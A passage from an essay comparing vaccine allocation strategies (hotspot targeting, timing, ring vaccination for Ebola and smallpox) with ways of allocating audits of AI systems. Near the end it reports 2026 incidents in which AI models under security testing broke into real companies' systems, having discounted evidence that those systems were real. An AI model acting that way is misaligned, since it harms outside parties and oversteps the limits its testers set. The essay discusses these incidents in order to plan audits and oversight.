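The ranking used cumulative infections up to mid-January 2021 rather than growth or current incidence, but the same neighbourhoods still had far more new infections than others in March. A cumulative count works when the same places stay at high risk, and would work badly for an infection that moves from place to place. In Ontario, crowded housing and jobs that people couldn't do from home kept the risk high in the same neighbourhoods.

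Ontario partly adopted this approach. On 13 April it announced that 25% of its vaccine would go to 114 hotspots and the rest would be spread evenly by population. The hotspots held 30% of the population, so with their share of the rest they would get 47.5% of the supply. The province chose them mainly by cumulative infections, but it also considered outbreaks and low testing rates, the second of which helps account for uncounted cases. For the first two weeks of May, it raised the hotspots' dedicated share to half, and it planned to return to per-capita distribution in the week of 17 May, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Ontario promises 18+ vaccine access by end of May*.

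Coverage rose quickly. The City of Toronto's *Team Toronto vaccination sprint strategy getting results* describes a week in which the city tripled the doses available in 13 postal areas, and the share of adults there with a first dose rose from about 12% to more than 35%, roughly the city-wide average. A government statement in Bob Bailey MPP's *Over 50 per cent of Ontario Adults Receive First Dose* (2021) reports that by 11 May more than 54% of adults living or working in the province's hotspots had received a first dose, and that coverage was higher there than elsewhere.

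The Toronto Star's *Hot-spot clinics not robust enough* reports less favourable results from an independent study of Toronto neighbourhoods. The study found that coverage in high-risk neighbourhoods was 5.8 percentage points behind that in low-risk ones in April, and still 1.7 points behind in mid-June. The government's figures covered the whole province and included people who only worked in a hotspot, which may explain part of the disagreement. Timing may also explain some of it, because the Star's own analysis in June found that hotspots were falling behind again, after the extra supply was due to end.

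It is harder to establish whether the extra doses prevented infections. Western News' *Even with equal vaccination rates, COVID-19 hotspots still have higher infection rates* (2021), apparently describing the same study, reports that infections spread more slowly in neighbourhoods where coverage rose quickly. Yet between April and June, high-risk neighbourhoods had 421 more cases per 100,000 residents than low-risk ones. Neither finding shows whether targeting worked. The hotspots started with several times the incidence of other areas, and the gap might have been wider without the extra doses. The neighbourhoods where coverage rose quickly may also have differed in other ways. A better test would compare neighbourhoods that barely qualified as hotspots with ones that narrowly missed out.

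In *The impact of COVID-19 vaccine distribution channels on equity-deserving populations*, Katz, Aubrey-Bassler and colleagues (2026) compared vaccination coverage over time as Manitoba, Ontario, and Newfoundland and Labrador opened new vaccination channels, including mobile teams, workplace clinics and pop-up sites. A month after these opened, coverage had generally risen less among disadvantaged groups than among everyone else. The study had poor data on where people got their doses, and it measured vaccination, not infection, so we can't use it to determine whether Ontario's hotspot allocation reduced illness. It does cast doubt on the models' shared assumption that doses sent to a place reach the people there who most need them.

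## When vaccinating the worst-hit place prevents fewer cases

Vaccinating a hotspot can prevent fewer cases than vaccinating elsewhere, even when the doses reach the people there who need them. The simulations that favour targeting hotspots mostly start vaccination while most of the hotspot's residents are still susceptible, and they assume that people who recover stay immune. If either condition doesn't hold, another place may be the better choice. The best place can also change with the number of doses, for example when there are 8,000 instead of 2,000.

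### When the vaccine arrives late

Health authorities often can't start vaccinating until an outbreak is well under way, and by then the hotspot may have few cases left to prevent. *Reactive vaccination in the presence of disease hotspots* (Azman and Lessler, 2015) studied this problem for a disease like cholera. At the time, the World Health Organization's cholera stockpile held enough vaccine for a million people, while an estimated 1.4 billion were at risk.

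Azman and Lessler's basic model has two places with 500,000 residents each. Each place starts with one case, and people stay infectious for three days on average. Each has its own local reproduction number, between 0.75 and 2.5, and the hotspot is the place with the higher one. Coupling, the share of their time that residents spend in the other place, ranges from zero to 20%, a level similar to that between neighbourhoods in a city. The vaccine works perfectly, the campaign takes one day, and there are at most enough doses for one place. They varied the campaign's date and the number of doses, and compared giving every dose to the hotspot, giving every dose to the other place, and sharing doses in proportion to population. They also ran versions with up to five places.

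Targeting the hotspot was typically best when vaccination started early, sharing proportionally when it started later, and targeting the other places when it started later still. Targeting the hotspot usually stopped being best before the combined epidemic peaked. Where every place could sustain an outbreak, it was often best only if vaccination began before 10% to 20% of the cases expected without a vaccine had occurred. The first 10% always occurred before the peak in both places, usually while infections were still growing exponentially, so a planner who waits for the peak to confirm where the hotspot is will generally be too late for targeting it to be the best policy.

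A calculation for two invented towns shows how quickly the advantage of vaccinating the hotspot can disappear. The towns have the same populations and infectious period as in the model, but no contact with each other. The reproduction number is 2.5 in the hotspot and 1.5 in the slower town. There are 100,000 doses, and vaccinators don't test anyone for immunity first.

| Date of vaccination | Infections prevented if all doses go to the hotspot | Infections prevented if all doses go to the slower town |
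|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | about 128,000 | about 166,000 |
| Day 27 | about 38,000 | about 166,000 |

The hotspot's epidemic peaks on about day 27, when 60% of its residents have caught the disease, so 60% of doses given there at that point do nothing. In the slower town, fewer than 300 people have caught it by then, and its peak is more than six weeks away.

The slower town is the better choice even on day 0, for a different reason. Immunising a fifth of its residents lowers the reproduction number from 1.5 to 1.2, which keeps the epidemic fairly small. Immunising a fifth of the hotspot's residents lowers it from 2.5 to 2, and the epidemic still infects most of the people it can reach. This fits Azman and Lessler's finding that, when places have no contact and there is too little vaccine to bring the slower place's reproduction number below 1, the slower place should get the doses whatever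 the date.

Contact between the places brings infections from the hotspot to the other place sooner, so the two epidemics happen closer together and the slower place no longer has extra weeks in which to vaccinate. Contact also weakens the protection people get from their neighbours' vaccinations, because they can catch the disease from outside. In closely linked places, early vaccination works best in the hotspot, and if authorities can vaccinate before the outbreak starts, vaccinating the hotspot first is best however many doses there are. In weakly linked places that can each sustain an outbreak, targeting the hotspot is rarely best. The choice of policy also matters less as contact increases.

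The other places' reproduction numbers matter as much as the coupling. If they are below 1, outbreaks there die out unless new cases keep arriving, and the hotspot should usually get the vaccine even late in the epidemic. Group B in the earlier example had a reproduction number below 1, which is part of why doses in group A did so much more. If the other places' reproduction numbers are well above 1, targeting the hotspot is almost never best, and any advantage is small. Azman and Lessler conclude that authorities in closely linked areas should generally share vaccine between the places that can sustain an outbreak, and target a hotspot only when they think the epidemic depends on that hotspot.

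The best group to vaccinate within one place can also change during an epidemic. *Optimizing Vaccine Allocation at Different Points in Time during an Epidemic* (Matrajt and Longini, 2010) models pandemic influenza in a rich country where each case initially infects 1.6 others. With enough vaccine for 15% of the population, the best plan for preventing hospital admissions always covered children at high medical risk. Before the peak, the remaining doses went to other children, who spread the infection most. After the peak, they went to high-risk adults, because many of the children were already immune.

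Their results also show that the date matters much more than the choice of group. Even with the best allocation for each date, 0.3% of the population falls ill if vaccination happens on day 20, 3.8% on day 40, 16.5% on day 60 and 26.5% on day 80. By day 80, both plans do about equally badly. Azman and Lessler likewise found that starting early usually mattered much more than choosing the right place, particularly when every place could sustain an outbreak. Delaying vaccination a few weeks to work out the ideal allocation could easily lead to more cases than starting sooner with a mediocre one.

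### When the outbreak is still in one place

Azman and Lessler's model starts with a case in every place and is deterministic, so the same starting conditions always produce the same epidemic. Real outbreaks involve chance, and a small one may die out before it spreads elsewhere. Nguyen and Carlson (2016), in *Optimizing Real-Time Vaccine Allocation in a Stochastic SIR Model*, included chance by calculating the probability of every possible outcome. This takes a lot of computing, so their two cities have only 40 people each. At the start, one person in the first city is infected and nobody in the second is. Early in the outbreak, each infected person infects two others on average, over about a week.

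In one comparison, vaccination happens on day 5, and 5% of each person's contacts are in the other city. Giving 20 doses to the first city, the source of the outbreak, leads to about 11 infections on average. Giving 40 doses to the second city leads to about 15, and extra doses there make no difference because no one is left to vaccinate. This supports targeting, provided that the doses are given early.

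The best allocation can be opposite in stochastic and deterministic models. With little coupling, a short delay and enough vaccine for an eighth of the population, it is best to give every dose to the first city in Nguyen and Carlson's stochastic model, but to the second city in a deterministic version. In the deterministic version, even a very weak link always carries the infection across eventually, so the second city always faces an epidemic. In the stochastic model, vaccinating the first city may stop the outbreak before it reaches the second.

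The deterministic results against targeting are therefore more convincing for an epidemic that has taken hold in several places than for one that has just begun in a single place. The two approaches agree after a long delay. When the delay is more than 40 days and coupling is below 10%, Nguyen and Carlson also favour the second city, because the infection is dying out in the first and growing in the second. Their cities have only 40 people each, so the exact numbers mean little. But when Nguyen and Carlson increased the populations to 80, the best allocation moved slightly further towards the first city.

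### When the worst-hit place is already partly immune

An earlier wave can leave the worst-hit place with fewer people to protect. *Optimal Vaccine Allocation for Pandemic Stabilization* (Ma, Liu and Olshevsky, 2021) modelled COVID-19 in the 62 counties of New York State, using case data from 1 December 2020 and mobile-phone data on movement. With enough vaccine for 5% of the state's population, the allocation that would make infections decline fastest gave none to the counties of New York City and Long Island, although most of the state's people and infections were there. In the first month of the real campaign, most of the state's vaccine went to those counties.

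Ma and colleagues suggest this is because more residents of these counties had already had the disease and people there spent more time at home, so they were less likely to catch it or pass it on. Over 500 simulated days, the calculated allocation led to fewer cases and deaths than sharing vaccine by population or by each county's cumulative cases.

The comparison does not include targeting by current infections, so it doesn't contradict the studies that favour that policy. It is better evidence against targeting by cumulative cases, which reflect immunity from past infection as well as present risk. That evidence does not apply where the same places stay at high risk, as Ontario's hotspots did. The New York result also depends on people continuing to stay at home. If city residents had started going out more after December, the model's allocation would have left them without vaccine as their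 risk rose.

### When people can catch the infection again

Some diseases, such as gonorrhoea, leave no immunity, so people who recover can catch them again. In *Optimal control of epidemics in metapopulations*, Rowthorn, Laxminarayan and Gilligan studied how to share a scarce drug for such a disease between two linked regions of equal size. The drug only speeds up recovery in people already infected, and the budget at each moment is fixed and can't be saved for later. The aim is to minimize total infection over time, with later infections counting for less.

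The intuitive policy is to treat people in the more infected region until the two regions are level and then to divide the drug equally. Using a mathematical argument with some steps supported by simulation, Rowthorn and colleagues showed that this is the worst policy available. The best one they found treats everyone it can in the less infected region and sends only the leftovers to the other. They couldn't prove that nothing is better, but it did best from every point on a grid of 10,000 starting conditions. Three of their examples show how much is at stake:

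| Infected at the start | Long-run result, more infected region first | Long-run result, less infected region first | Extra infection from the worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% and 16.5% | None in either region | None in either region | 5% |
| 8.5% and 18% | 69% in both | None in either region | 30% |
| 10% and 25% | 69% in both | 19% and 80% | 19% |

The policies differ most in the second row, where one eliminates the disease and the other leaves more than two-thirds of people infected. The difference in the last column is only 30% because infections in the distant future count for little.

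The reason is that an infected person in the less-infected region meets more people who can still catch the disease. If 10% of a region is infected, nine in ten of the people they meet there could catch it, compared with six in ten if 40% is infected. Curing someone in the first region therefore prevents about one and a half times as much local transmission. This advantage shrinks as the regions become more closely linked, and disappears when people are as likely to infect someone in the other region as in their own.

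This result is about treatment and does not apply directly to vaccination. Curing someone removes a source of infection, so it does the most good where many people are still susceptible, whereas a dose of vaccine tends to do more where the force of infection is high.

Rowthorn and colleagues got mixed results when they simulated diseases that leave people immune. Ndeffo Mbah and Gilligan (2011), in *Resource Allocation for Epidemic Control in Metapopulations*, therefore looked at temporary immunity, again with a drug for infected people. From all 705,078 starting conditions, the best of the policies they compared was to treat the more infected region first and later switch to the less infected one. If immunity faded very quickly, the less infected region should have priority throughout, which agrees with Rowthorn and colleagues. If immunity lasted a very long time, switching twice did better.

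The single switch is hard to time because the right moment depends on how fast the disease spreads, how long immunity lasts and how many people were infected at the start, which authorities rarely know accurately during an epidemic. Ndeffo Mbah and Gilligan also tested a proportional policy that gives every infected person the same chance of treatment. Below a certain reproduction number, it did almost as well (for instance, within 10%) as the policies that put one region first. That threshold was higher when the drug worked better. The results were similar with ten regions, whether each had contact with all the others or only with its two neighbours. For a slowly spreading disease, a planner who doesn't know when to switch therefore loses little by using the proportional policy.

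### When a small share achieves too little

The value of a dose can also depend on how many other doses go to the same place. *Dose-optimal vaccine allocation over multiple populations* (Duijzer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2015) studies populations that have no contact with each other. It divides the benefit of vaccination into a direct effect, which protects the people who get a dose, and a herd effect, which spares some unvaccinated people because fewer people around them are infectious. The paper proves that in a standard epidemic model, if vaccination starts early enough, each extra dose adds more to the herd effect than the one before until a certain point, after which each adds less.

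In a population of 10,000 where 1% are infected at the start and each infected person initially infects two others, their equation implies that the first 1,000 doses prevent about 1,360 infections, counting both effects. The fourth thousand prevent about 1,520, because by then the epidemic is close to the point where it can't grow. The sixth thousand prevent only about 540, since few people are left to protect. The average benefit per dose is highest when about 42% of susceptible people are vaccinated, which is less than the 50% or so that would stop the epidemic from growing at all.

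With several populations, the best plan is to bring some of them close to their most efficient level and leave the others with little or nothing. Which populations to choose depends on the size of the stock, as an example from Duijzer and colleagues with three populations shows:

| Doses available | To the population of 10,000 | To the population of 20,000 | To the population of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
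| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 20,000 | 3,600 | 0 | 16,400 |
| 30,000 | 4,100 | 8,500 | 17,400 |

The smallest population gets all the doses when there are 2,000 and none when there are 8,000, because 8,000 is close to the most efficient amount for the middle population. The smallest population's risk is no lower in the second case.

These abrupt changes bring a modest benefit. With 8,000 doses, the best allocation produces a herd effect 21% larger than allocating doses in proportion to population, the biggest improvement in the example. But the direct effect is the same under both policies, so the number of people who escape infection because of the vaccine rises by only about 6%. With 30,000 doses there is almost no difference. Duijzer and colleagues found that the abrupt changes persisted when transmission between populations was 1% as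 strong as within them, but disappeared at 10%. Even then, the best use of a small stock still favoured some populations over others.

Thresholds can be much sharper for diseases that people can catch again. In *Resource Allocation for Epidemic Control Across Multiple Sub-populations*, Dangerfield, Vyska and Gilligan (2019) considered many separate populations, such as different tree species in a forest, each with its own disease. A central planner divides the treatment once and can't move it later. The best plan is to give some populations all the treatment they can use and the rest to one other. They treated this choice as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space. Their method came close to the best possible result and did far better than dividing the treatment equally or in proportion to population.

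Their formula shows why spreading treatment too thinly fails. Take two equal populations with 10% of each infected, where every infected person initially infects two others and treatment doubles the speed of recovery. Without treatment, infection would settle at 50% in both populations. Suppose there is enough treatment for 9% of one population at any time. If the planner divides it equally, infection settles at 45% in both. If one population gets it all, the disease eventually disappears there and settles at 50% in the other, for an overall level of 25%. The minimum treatment needed to eliminate the disease from one population depends on how early treatment starts. In this example, it is enough for a little over 8% of that population, but it would be 12% if a fifth were infected at the start.

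In the model of Duijzer and colleagues, vaccine has no such minimum, because even the first dose prevents more than one infection. So a planner needs to know whether a half-measure achieves about half as much or almost nothing. The same question arises for very short audits.

### When priorities should change during the campaign

Most of these studies assume a single delivery of vaccine or treatment that planners can't move later. Vaccine usually arrives over months, so planners can adjust their priorities. Feng, Tian and Zhou (2025), in *Dynamic Vaccine Prioritization via Non-Markovian Final-state Optimization*, developed a method that recalculates priorities every day. It estimates how much one more dose in each age group would reduce the final number of infections, deaths or years of life lost, and divides that day's supply accordingly. Like the dose-by-dose procedure of Miura and colleagues,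 it selects the most useful next dose, but it measures usefulness by the effect on the whole remaining epidemic instead of on near-term transmission.

In one test, the daily supply covered 0.14% of the population and the goal was to minimise infections. Vaccination began with 10-to-19-year-olds, who have many contacts. When each case initially infected 1.5 others, this group remained a priority, but from day 50 it shared the supply with people in their thirties, and later with other adults too. When each case infected 2.5 others, the whole supply moved to people in their thirties after 11 days. In a fast epidemic, the benefit of vaccinating teenagers falls quickly because so many are already infected. In a slow one, more of the decline comes from vaccination itself, so the benefits of vaccinating each group gradually become equal and it makes sense to split the supply.

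The daily method did better than every fixed order of age groups that Feng and colleagues tried. If transmission stayed at the lower level, the best fixed order for preventing infections put under-20s first. If transmission increased partway through, it was better to put people aged 20 to 49 first, so a planner who had committed to the first order would have chosen wrongly. The daily method's advantage over a method that also updates every day but counts only near-term effects was small for infections and large for deaths in slow epidemics. The daily method isn't always best, because each day's calculation leaves out future deliveries, and in some long campaigns the near-term method saved slightly more years of life.

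These results concern age groups, but the same approach could rank places. A planner would need current estimates of how many people in each place are still susceptible and how fast the infection is spreading there. Where those estimates are poor, the models still suggest a reasonable starting policy for many situations:

| Condition | Best policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination starts early and the places are closely linked | Hotspot first | Its infections would soon reach the other places |
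| The outbreak is still in one place | That place first | The infection may die out before it spreads |
| The other places can't sustain an outbreak | Hotspot first, usually even late | Outbreaks elsewhere depend on imported cases |
| Vaccination starts late and several places can sustain an outbreak | Proportional shares, then the other places | Many people in the hotspot have already been infected |
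| An earlier wave left the worst-hit place partly immune | Places with more susceptible people | More doses go to people who need them |
| People can be reinfected and the scarce resource is a drug | Less infected region first | Each cure prevents more new infections there |
| Immunity is temporary and the scarce resource is a drug | More infected region first, then one switch | The region where a cure prevents most infections changes over time |
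| As above, but the disease spreads slowly | An equal chance of treatment for everyone infected | Other policies do only slightly better |
| Places have little contact and the vaccine stock is small | Enough for a few places, little or none for the rest | Doses reinforce each other up to a point |
| Supply arrives over months | Recalculate priorities regularly | Infection and vaccination both change the value of the next dose |

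## Ring vaccination and the limit set by tracing capacity

The policies compared so far rank places or age groups. Ring vaccination ranks people by their connection to a known case, regardless of how many infections their district has or how fast the number is rising. An equivalent audit policy would start with systems that have something in common with one that has just failed. Ring vaccination can stop a small outbreak with very few doses, but health workers have to find the right people quickly, and they can run out of time to do so well before they run out of vaccine.

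### From one case to a ring

A ring starts with a confirmed case. In a 2025 trial in Uganda of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, a team first asked the patient's community for permission to approach it. The team then identified everyone in contact with the patient in the previous 21 days, according to Global Health NOW's *Launching vaccine trial during Ebola outbreak* (2025). Vaccinators offer doses to these contacts and usually to their contacts as well. Health workers isolate the patient and watch the contacts for symptoms, and anyone who falls ill becomes the centre of a new ring.

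Contacts of contacts matter because vaccination takes time to work. *Containing Ebola at the Source with Ring Vaccination* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2016) allows two days to define a ring, obtain consent and vaccinate, and four more for immunity to develop. Some of the patient's contacts may already be infected by then. Vaccinating the people around those contacts gives them a chance to become immune before the infection reaches them.

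Each layer of contacts adds many people. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* (Porco, Holbrook and colleagues, 2004) simulates smallpox with an average of four people per household and eight per workplace or social group. If everyone belonged to one household and one such group, a patient would have three contacts at home and seven at work. The three at home would have 21 colleagues between them, and the seven at work would have 21 housemates. That makes 52 people to find for a single case. Fifty-two doses is very little vaccine, but finding those people takes many interviews and visits.

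Merler and colleagues compared the doses needed in a simulated district of Sierra Leone with 375,000 residents, where each person with Ebola initially infected 1.6 others. When ring vaccination contained an outbreak, it used an average of 14 rings and 847 doses. Vaccinating 65% of eligible people within 20 km of the first case used an average of 43,027 doses, about 50 times as many.

### The trial in Guinea

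The best evidence for ring vaccination comes from a trial in Guinea in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic. The trial team drew a ring of contacts and contacts of contacts around each new case, then randomly assigned whole rings to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports the final results. The immediate group had 51 rings and the delayed group had 47, with about 4,500 people in each.

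Ten or more days after random assignment, nobody vaccinated in the immediate group developed Ebola, compared with 16 eligible people in the delayed group. This gives an estimated efficacy of 100% (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 100%). The analysis excludes cases from the first ten days because those people had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them.

The benefit to a whole ring is smaller, because some members refuse the vaccine or can't have it. Merler and colleagues cite the trial's interim estimate of 75.1% effectiveness for rings, which has wide uncertainty. The trial also can't show how ring vaccination performs when tracing is poor, because tracers had already listed the people in both groups. The comparison therefore measures the added benefit of prompt vaccination after tracing.

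Ring vaccination became routine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) during the 2018 to 2020 outbreak, when over 300,000 people received the vaccine, according to *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*. Among people in those rings who were uninfected ten days after vaccination, 0.16 per 1,000 developed Ebola over roughly the next three weeks, the trade publication Contagion (2025) reported. The rate in Guinea's delayed group had been 4.64 per 1,000. Some of this very large difference may come from comparing outbreaks in different countries, several years apart.

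### Rings in the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

The Ugandan trial began on 3 February 2025, four days after the government declared the outbreak. The first ring contained about 40 people, according to DevelopmentAid's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches in Uganda*. IAVI (2025), the vaccine's developer, reported that the outbreak ended with 14 cases and four deaths. That is too few cases to show much about how well the vaccine works, but the trial showed how quickly a prepared team can set up rings.

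Later that year, the DRC had an outbreak centred on Bulape, with 64 cases and 45 deaths, according to ReliefWeb. Vaccinators began with contacts, their contacts and health workers, then extended the campaign to whole communities. They reached more than 47,500 people, according to Gavi's *Three months to halt Ebola*. That is over 700 people per case, far more than a ring contains, so we can't credit the rings alone with ending the outbreak. Tracing also went well. On 5 October, health workers saw 98.6% of the 1,985 contacts they were following, according to allAfrica. WHO's *Ebola situation report DRC/25/05* (2025) gives a figure of 91.0% a week later, when only 572 contacts remained.

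The outbreak that began in the DRC in May 2026 is far larger. By 2 December it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers had been reaching 79% to 84% of listed contacts each week, against a target of 95%. The list is also incomplete. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths happen in the community, which shows that health workers are still identifying infections too late, according to Africa CDC's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Armed conflict makes it harder to find infections and reach contacts. About 1,000 contacts fled after rebels attacked one town in November, according to Cullinan's *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (2026).

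Poor tracing only partly explains the outbreak's size, because this species of the virus has no approved vaccine. The Tumaini trial is enrolling contacts of confirmed patients to test several candidates. It started with Ervebo, the vaccine from the Guinea trial, and added one designed for this species on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). An expert panel had warned that Ervebo might do little to reduce transmission, though it might prevent deaths, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*.

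Even with an effective vaccine, ring vaccination would now need many doses. According to Africa CDC's statement, there are 400 to 500 new cases a week. In the simulations by Merler and colleagues, a ring takes about 60 doses, so a separate ring for every case would use 24,000 to 30,000 doses a week. The DRC's first allocation of Ervebo included 20,000 doses for the trial, according to WHO (2026). Rings overlap, so fewer doses would be needed, but more cases also mean more people to trace.

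### The smallpox dispute

Two groups of modellers disagreed in the early 2000s about whether tracers could keep up. The United States was preparing for a possible smallpox attack, and its interim plan relied on ring vaccination. Kaplan, Craft and Wein (2002), in *Emergency response to a smallpox attack*, argued for vaccinating everyone as soon as the authorities recognised an attack. The smallpox vaccine can prevent the disease if given within a few days of infection. If cases produce new contacts faster than a limited staff can reach them, a queue forms, and people wait in it past the point where the vaccine helps. Kaplan and colleagues called this a "race to trace" and expected the tracers to fall behind.

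Porco and colleagues kept the limit on staff but added households, workplaces and social groups. Each simulation started with ten cases in a population of 10,000, and an outbreak counted as contained if it stayed below 500 cases within 250 days. They created 1,000 versions of the disease, each consistent with what is known about historical smallpox, and ran each version 100 times. Ring vaccination was usually enough if tracers found 95% of household contacts and 80% of workplace and social contacts, even if they found no casual contacts. On average, containment became nearly certain once tracers could trace 50 to 60 people a day, or five or six per initial case.

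Those tracing rates are high but plausible. Porco and colleagues checked records of 13 meningococcal disease investigations in San Francisco, in which health workers had reached all 62 household contacts and 32 of the 38 workplace and social contacts.

When tracers find a smaller proportion of contacts, extra capacity does little to help. The last two columns below give the share of the 1,000 versions in which all 100 simulated outbreaks stayed contained, assuming that health workers isolate traced contacts almost as soon as they fall ill:

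| Household contacts found | Workplace and social contacts found | People traced per day | Contained, tracing contacts only | Contained, tracing contacts of contacts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 50 | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| 95% | 85% | 200 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 50 | 52.1% | 72.0% |
| 75% | 60% | 200 | 53.0% | 78.6% |

With the lower tracing rates, quadrupling capacity adds about one percentage point if tracers look only for direct contacts. In the model, tracers who fail to find someone don't try again, so extra staff can't reach the people they miss. Tracing contacts of contacts helps more, because tracers can reach people before the infection does.

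With too few staff, however, tracing contacts of contacts does harm. In one set of simulations of an unusually severe outbreak, it made the epidemic worse when tracers could reach 20 people a day and better when they could reach 40. A rough calculation suggests why. With the household and group sizes given earlier, and 95% and 80% of contacts found, each case leads to about 8 direct contacts and 32 contacts of contacts. Ten cases therefore lead to about 85 direct contacts and 400 people in total. At 20 a day, tracers would need about four days to reach the direct contacts alone and 20 days to reach everyone. Smallpox symptoms typically appear 10 to 14 days after infection, so some direct contacts would fall ill while tracers were visiting people at lower risk. At 40 a day, tracers would reach everyone in ten days. The calculation ignores new cases, which would lengthen the queue.

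Speed can matter as much as staff numbers. Porco and colleagues compared two tracing speeds. Fast tracing took one day for household contacts and two for other contacts, while slow tracing took five and ten days. In the severe outbreak, faster tracing cut the average number of infections from 3,587 to 238 and raised the chance of containment from 1% to 99%. But that scenario was unusually sensitive to speed. In about two-thirds of the 1,000 versions based on historical smallpox, faster tracing changed the chance of containment by less than 2.5 percentage points, and in about a fifth it changed it by 20 points or more.

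### What the two sides assumed

Both models limit the number of staff, so that limit doesn't explain their disagreement. One important difference is when patients become infectious. Porco and colleagues note that Kaplan and colleagues assumed full infectiousness before symptoms began, which gives each patient time to infect others before anyone can notice the illness. In the Porco model, infectiousness starts low and peaks once the rash appears, as most historical evidence suggests.

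In simulations by Porco and colleagues, extra tracing capacity could compensate for a short period of hidden transmission but not for a long one. When patients were fully infectious from the start of the fever, two or three days before the rash, and tracers could reach 40 people a day, the outbreak escaped control in every run. Doubling the number of tracings made no difference. When patients were fully infectious only from the day before the rash, 36% of outbreaks escaped at 40 tracings a day, and none did at 80.

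The models also differ in how they represent contacts. Kaplan and colleagues did not separately track patients' close contacts, who are the most likely to catch smallpox and the easiest to find. Tracking them separately favours ring vaccination, because tracers can reach a large share of future cases by visiting a few households and workplaces.

Much of the benefit in the later model comes from monitoring contacts rather than vaccinating them. When Porco and colleagues assumed the vaccine had no effect, isolation and monitoring still contained 55% of outbreaks with 40 tracings a day, and all of them with 90. In the severe outbreak, if traced contacts who fell ill were diagnosed no faster than anyone else, tracers had to find over 98% of contacts to contain it, even with unlimited vaccinators.

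The evidence on when smallpox spreads makes the later model more convincing for natural smallpox. It doesn't settle how to respond to a deliberately released strain, which might behave differently, and Porco and colleagues recommended planning for both mass and ring vaccination. Combining the two also reduced deaths in simulations. Vaccinating 2% of the population (200 people) a day resulted in an average of 47.7 deaths, and adding five ring vaccinations a day lowered that to 33.7.

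Ebola also spreads mainly after symptoms begin and between people who know each other, which makes it well suited to ring vaccination. But Merler and colleagues found that ring vaccination contained far fewer simulated outbreaks as transmission rose. Among outbreaks that would otherwise have passed 300 cases, it contained nearly all when each case infected 1.4 others on average, about 40% at 1.8 and almost none at 2.4 or above. They considered it highly effective up to about 1.6, the low end of the 1.6 to 2.2 estimated for the West African epidemic.

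Ring vaccination can work above that limit if health services improve in other ways, but this takes much more capacity than the original limit assumes. Merler and colleagues simulated hospitalizing patients two or three days after symptoms began instead of four, vaccinating 90% of eligible people in each ring instead of 65%, including everyone within 2 km in the ring, and restricting movement. With all of these measures, nearly every simulated outbreak was contained even when each case infected 2.6 others.

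### When one AI system fails

For AI, the equivalent of a confirmed case is a serious flaw that someone has reproduced or traced to its cause. A ring policy would respond by checking other systems that share the faulty component, which might be the model, a tool the model uses, a software package or a test setup. These checks would be much quicker than full audits because the auditors would already know what to look for.

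Auditors need a list of systems to check. A developer that runs a model on its own servers knows which customers use it, and the supplier of a paid tool has similar records. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete list, because anyone can download a copy and run it privately. Those copies resemble the casual contacts that Porco and colleagues assumed no one could trace. If records cover only three-quarters of the affected deployments, hiring more auditors won't find the rest, but a public warning might reach their operators, who could then check their own systems.

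Tracing work can quickly outgrow the staff. In a hypothetical case, auditors confirm a flaw in a document-reading tool that 60 deployments use. Each check takes half a day, so checking all 60 takes 30 auditor-days. Those deployments share other components with 1,200 more, which would take another 600 auditor-days to check. A team of ten has 100 auditor-days every two working weeks. If it confirms one such flaw in that time, it can check every deployment that uses the tool and have 70 auditor-days left for other work. To check the other 1,200 as well in the same two weeks, it would need more than six times as many auditors.

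The second layer is usually not worth checking anyway. In an epidemic, a contact's contacts are at risk because the contact may already be infected. A flaw in a document-reading tool doesn't endanger a deployment that merely shares a payment system with one of the tool's users, unless the harm can pass from system to system. Auditors should therefore check the systems that use the faulty component, including products that bundle it under another name, and ignore other connections. If they misidentify the faulty component, they will check the wrong systems.

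### The security-test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic also judged that the models had acted recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September) reported incidents involving other developers.

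Anthropic's account gives reasons to check two separate rings. The first, because of the misconfiguration, is every other test that used the same setup, whichever model was involved. The second, because of the recklessness, is the same models in other settings where they can reach outside systems. The first ring probably takes less work to check, because a company can search its records of past tests for unexpected connections without running new tests.

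Checking a ring of only Anthropic's models would have missed the incidents at Meta and Google, whereas checking a ring of similar security tests across the industry could have found them. No single company could have organised those checks, because each holds only its own test records. Someone would have had to alert the other developers and ask them to search their records, as a health department does when a patient's contacts live in another district.

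The order of the reports is consistent with a ring policy working informally, with one company's disclosure prompting the others to look, but it doesn't establish that this happened. Companies that run similar tests at about the same time may discover similar problems independently, and questions from journalists or officials can also prompt a search. To find out, we would need to know when and why each company began searching its records. The incidents do show that, after the first one, there were others to find.

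A ring policy can't replace a general ranking of deployments, because it does nothing until someone confirms a failure. In the smallpox simulations, even a few ring vaccinations a day saved lives during a mass campaign, which suggests combining the two. An audit body could reserve some of its hours for following up failures and assign the rest by volume, growth or another measure. It could also record how many newly confirmed failures occur in systems that were already on its lists. If most occur elsewhere, as most Ebola deaths in the DRC now occur outside treatment centres, the body is missing too many connections and should improve its lists before hiring more people to check them.

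## What one audit changes, compared with one dose

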